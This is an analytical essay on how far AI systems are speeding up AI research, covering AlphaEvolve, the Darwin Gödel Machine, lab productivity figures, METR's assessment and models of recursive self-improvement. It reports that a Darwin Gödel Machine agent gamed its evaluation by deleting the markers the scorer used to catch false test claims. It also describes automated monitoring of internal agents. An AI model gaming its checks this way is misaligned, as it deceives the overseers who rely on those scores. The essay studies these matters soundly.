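A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI research accelerated, and AI systems now do a large part of that research. They contribute in at least five ways, some of which benefit the AI doing the work sooner than others.

| Work that AI does | Example | When the AI benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a company's code | An agent repairs the software that manages training runs | When the company trains a new model |
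| Tuning chips and training programs | An agent finds a faster way to do a calculation that training repeats | At the next training run, or sooner if the calculation also makes the model cheaper to run |
| Producing training data | A model writes solutions and a checker keeps the correct ones | At the next training run |
| Running experiments | An agent tries ten training methods and reports the best | At the next training run |
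| Rewriting the agent's own program | An agent gives itself a better tool for editing files | As soon as the new program runs |

Most of this work doesn't make AI better at research until people train a new model, which can take months. Rewriting the agent's program can improve the agent within hours, but it doesn't change the language model inside it.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It searches for better programs by combining language models with an automatic test. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the result, for example by timing it. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

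1. Choose a promising program from a database of earlier attempts, with a few others as examples.
2. Ask one of Google's Gemini models to suggest changes to the code.
3. Run the changed program and score it.
4. Store the program and its score, so that later attempts can build on it.

Bad suggestions do little harm because the test catches them. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969.

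AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which shortened the whole training run by 1 percent. The calculation had therefore taken up only about 5 percent of training time, since 0.05 × (1 − 1/1.23) is about 0.01. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

Gemini therefore helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. This is a feedback loop, but a weak one, because a model trained with 1 percent less computing is hardly any better at finding the next saving. If this were the only loop, k, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, would be far below 1.

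### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same month. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most real software, so the Darwin version tests its changes instead.

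The system starts with a simple coding agent, made of ordinary code wrapped around a fixed language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and gives a model the record of a task the agent failed. The model suggests a new feature, and the agent edits its own code to add it. The system tests the modified agent on programming problems and keeps it if it still works, even if it scores lower, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later.

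After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real bugs in public software, up from 20 percent at the start. It had gained better tools for editing files and had begun to make several attempts and choose among them. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, so that improvements in editing could not help with later changes, the results were worse. This is good evidence that some of the gains compounded.

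The system also cheated when the researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect these claims.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. A language model's equivalent of those algorithms is spread across billions of numerical settings, and nobody knows how to edit them the way a programmer edits code. AlphaEvolve improves programs that help train its underlying language model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improves the tools around its model. Neither edits the model's settings. People wrote both systems' tests and their rules for choosing which version to modify.

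Karnofsky asked how a program could tell whether a change to itself was an improvement. Current systems can do this on tasks with an automatic score, by trying the change and checking whether the score improves, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a line of research is worth a year's work.

### What the companies measure

The most detailed figures about AI's part in AI research come from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

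As a small test, Anthropic also gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing its checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The comparison between models is good evidence of growing skill, but the 52-fold speedup is weak evidence of how much agents can speed up real training. A program can run 52 times as fast only if it was wasting 98 percent of its time. Engineers have already tuned a company's main training code, and if that code runs at half its possible speed, an agent can at most double its speed.

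Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, then asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 to the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases, and that of Mythos Preview in 64 percent. On 127 other moments, in which the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers choose well 70 percent of the time, these rates imply that Mythos Preview would have the better idea in about a third of cases, which would make it useful as an adviser but a poor replacement for a researcher.

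In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research AI itself performs. The index uses a scale Epoch AI developed, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. None of the work reached AL5.

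Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that having AI judge AI-produced work is risky and that there is no standard method. The index could also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. Suppose researchers complete 100 tasks a week, and agents then add 35 small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. If each task counts equally, AI leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 percent, although people still do all of the original 100.

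OpenAI announced on 6 September that, based on its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system can save a lot of time even if it needs direction, but meeting this definition doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

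Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's researchers find agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much the agents add to research output.

### From code to research speed

If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, Amdahl's law gives

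```
speedup = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6
```

Even this overestimates how much faster research gets, because the 80 percent is a share of code and researchers do other things. Suppose they spend half their time coding. In a project that used to take 100 hours, coding drops from 50 hours to 14 and the other work still takes 50. The project now takes 64 hours, so research is only about 1.6 times as fast.

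The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mixture of work, but in practice they do more of whatever has become faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, therefore started from the amount of code. If every project needed code and thinking in fixed proportions, and coding took half the time, reducing coding time to zero would at most double the number of projects and the amount of code. Because the amount of code rose eightfold, either researchers now use far more code for each idea or much of the new code is of little use.

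In Kwa's simplest model, research output scales with the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of working time. If that share is one half, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output per researcher (8^0.5). This figure hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the model assumes. It changes more if AI writes longer programs to do the same job, and falls to around 2 if they have 1.83 times as many lines, roughly the central estimate from METR's experiment in early 2025. Kwa's overall guess was about 2.5 times.

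People's own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Surveys like this are unreliable. In the same METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. This shows that people can misjudge the direction of the effect as well as its size. It doesn't show that AI slows down Anthropic's staff, because the programmers were using older tools and many had little practice with them.

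Faster researchers still have to share a limited number of chips. Kwa cited a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

```
research speedup = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45
```

With the same amount of computing power, researchers who work 2.5 times as fast would speed up research about 1.7 times. Doubling the speed of research would take researchers who work about 3.5 times as fast. By the same rule, the employees' estimate of a fourfold speedup in their own work implies that research had already more than doubled in speed.

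In April 2026 Anthropic judged that AI was "well short" of having caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling due to AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reports that Anthropic also estimated that a doubling would require gains about ten times larger than those it had observed. The Redwood piece calls this estimate far too high and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. The disagreement is mostly about the extent to which computing power limits research, which no company has tested publicly.

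### Whether models are improving faster

If AI were greatly accelerating AI research, new models should be improving faster. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. AI was writing very little of AI companies' code at the time, so self-improvement probably didn't cause the speedup.

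Since then, scores have risen at a fairly steady rate. In Epoch's later data, they rose about 14 points a year from September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year. In roughly the same period, Claude went from writing a small share of Anthropic's code to most of it.

This is fairly strong evidence against a large acceleration before mid-2026. It's weaker evidence about what is happening now, because a model released in September reflects research done months earlier. AI may also have kept progress from slowing, since companies have been spending far more on research to get a similar yearly gain.

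AI also still seems to lack some abilities that research needs. In June Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Trehan and Chopra, in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the paper came out before Mythos Preview and Astra.

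Agents have done much better on a problem with a clear score. Anthropic had a group of them work on how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in work that took 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

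Ramez Naam argues from the companies' own data that an intelligence explosion is not under way. On his reading, OpenAI's models made no clear progress during 2026 on tasks taken from the company's real research. His argument is a useful check on rising benchmark scores, but scores on a small set of difficult tasks can stay flat for a while and then rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

The main evidence that AI is speeding up AI research came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central finding: progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR observed no bottleneck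 or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent more.

This contradicts Anthropic's denial less directly than it seems to. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 60 percent of the increase, the pace without AI's help would have been 1.4 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.4, or about 1.4. The finding is also compatible with Epoch's steady slope, which follows the best model from any company. One company can speed up by catching up with its rivals without making the frontier advance faster.

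METR's assessment is better evidence than a company's description of itself, but readers can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR also said much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but one year of data and a factor that might be as low as 1.3 are weak support for that conclusion.

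### How strong the feedback is

Doubling the speed of research once is not the same as an acceleration that keeps going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing. They describe three kinds of loop:

- New ideas affect how easy it is to find more ideas. In most industries this works against progress, because the easier discoveries come first.
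- Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. This is the core loop.
- More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce more capable models.

They then estimated the strength of the core loop, allowing for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It is the product of three quantities:

```
loop strength = r × u × s
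```

The first, r, is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Before coding agents came into wide use, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The last, s, is how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency improves the models. The researchers put it at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points, to a model's score on the Capabilities Index.

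The middle quantity, u, is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, r × u × s has to exceed 1, so u has to be more than about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured u properly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated it by taking the Anthropic employees' estimate of a fourfold gain and spreading it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That makes each point worth about 9 percent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold.

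Suppose a discovery doubles the efficiency of algorithms. At the threshold, the resulting models would roughly double research effort, which would in time double efficiency again, and the cycle would continue. At 9 percent a point, research effort rises only 1.48-fold. The next rounds bring gains of 1.25-fold and 1.13-fold, and later gains keep shrinking toward nothing. Efficiency still ends up nearly five times as high, compared with twice as high from the discovery alone. A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still speed up progress a great deal. This is one way to reconcile METR's finding with the model's conclusion.

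The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and it covers only people's work, while total research effort also includes computing. Kwa's estimate and Greenblatt's rule together imply that total effort rose about 1.7-fold, or little more than 3 percent per point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If all the growth came in the last eight points, the fourfold gain would mean 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold, and the 1.7-fold gain would mean about 7 percent, which is below it. The evidence therefore suggests that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, but anyone who believes the employees' estimate has reason to doubt that.

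Two of the paper's authors wrote in METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. More data may not settle the matter. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that experts can interpret the same figures differently because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### What computing power limits

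Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If each idea needs a thousand chips for a week, a company with ten times as many ideas needs ten times as many chips to test them all in the same time. Agents could help by choosing experiments better or by learning more from small ones, but both require judgement, which is their weakest skill.

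Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs. In an extreme case the paper considers, capability is the amount of training computing, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms, A. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. The real relationship is probably less strict. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and might find others if they had fewer chips.

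Improvements can also run out in the areas where AI helps most. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. If training has two equally expensive parts and agents make one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by about half, and further work on that part saves almost nothing. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow down unless agents also learned to improve the other part.

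The third loop, in which better models earn money that buys more chips, can loosen these limits, but only slowly. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and companies have to find electricity and sites for it. In the United States, local opposition led to at least 20 data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. A takeoff lasting weeks would therefore have to rely almost entirely on better use of existing chips. Over several years, more chips could contribute as much as better algorithms.

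### Karnofsky's order of events and Tallinn's prediction

Karnofsky expected useful self-improvement to come with or after strong general ability. Against this view, AI now does much of the engineering in AI research even though its research judgement is still weaker than that of good researchers. But the same models also do well in mathematics, medicine and many other subjects, and the evidence for a great acceleration is still weak. So far, general ability and help with AI research have grown together, which fits neither Karnofsky's order nor Yudkowsky's idea that the process might begin with an AI that was good at programming and poor at most other things.

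Karnofsky's reason for expecting this order has held up less well. He thought developers would have to understand general intelligence before they could tell a program how to judge its own modifications. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine instead used tests of speed and success on particular tasks. AI has also begun helping to build better AI, though it cannot yet cure every disease, which is the reverse of the order he described to Tallinn.

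Tallinn was right that developers would use early AI systems to build later ones, and his comparison with compilers was good. Programmers use a compiler to build its successor but still decide what the successor should do. Similarly, people at Anthropic and OpenAI still set the research priorities.

Tallinn also expected competition to reduce the time that systems spend waiting for people. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Another automated system reviewed the records afterward and sent about 50 cases a week to people. Karnofsky imagined developers considering an AI's suggestions before acting on them. Developers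 at Anthropic still do this for the direction of the research, but another program now checks most of the individual steps.
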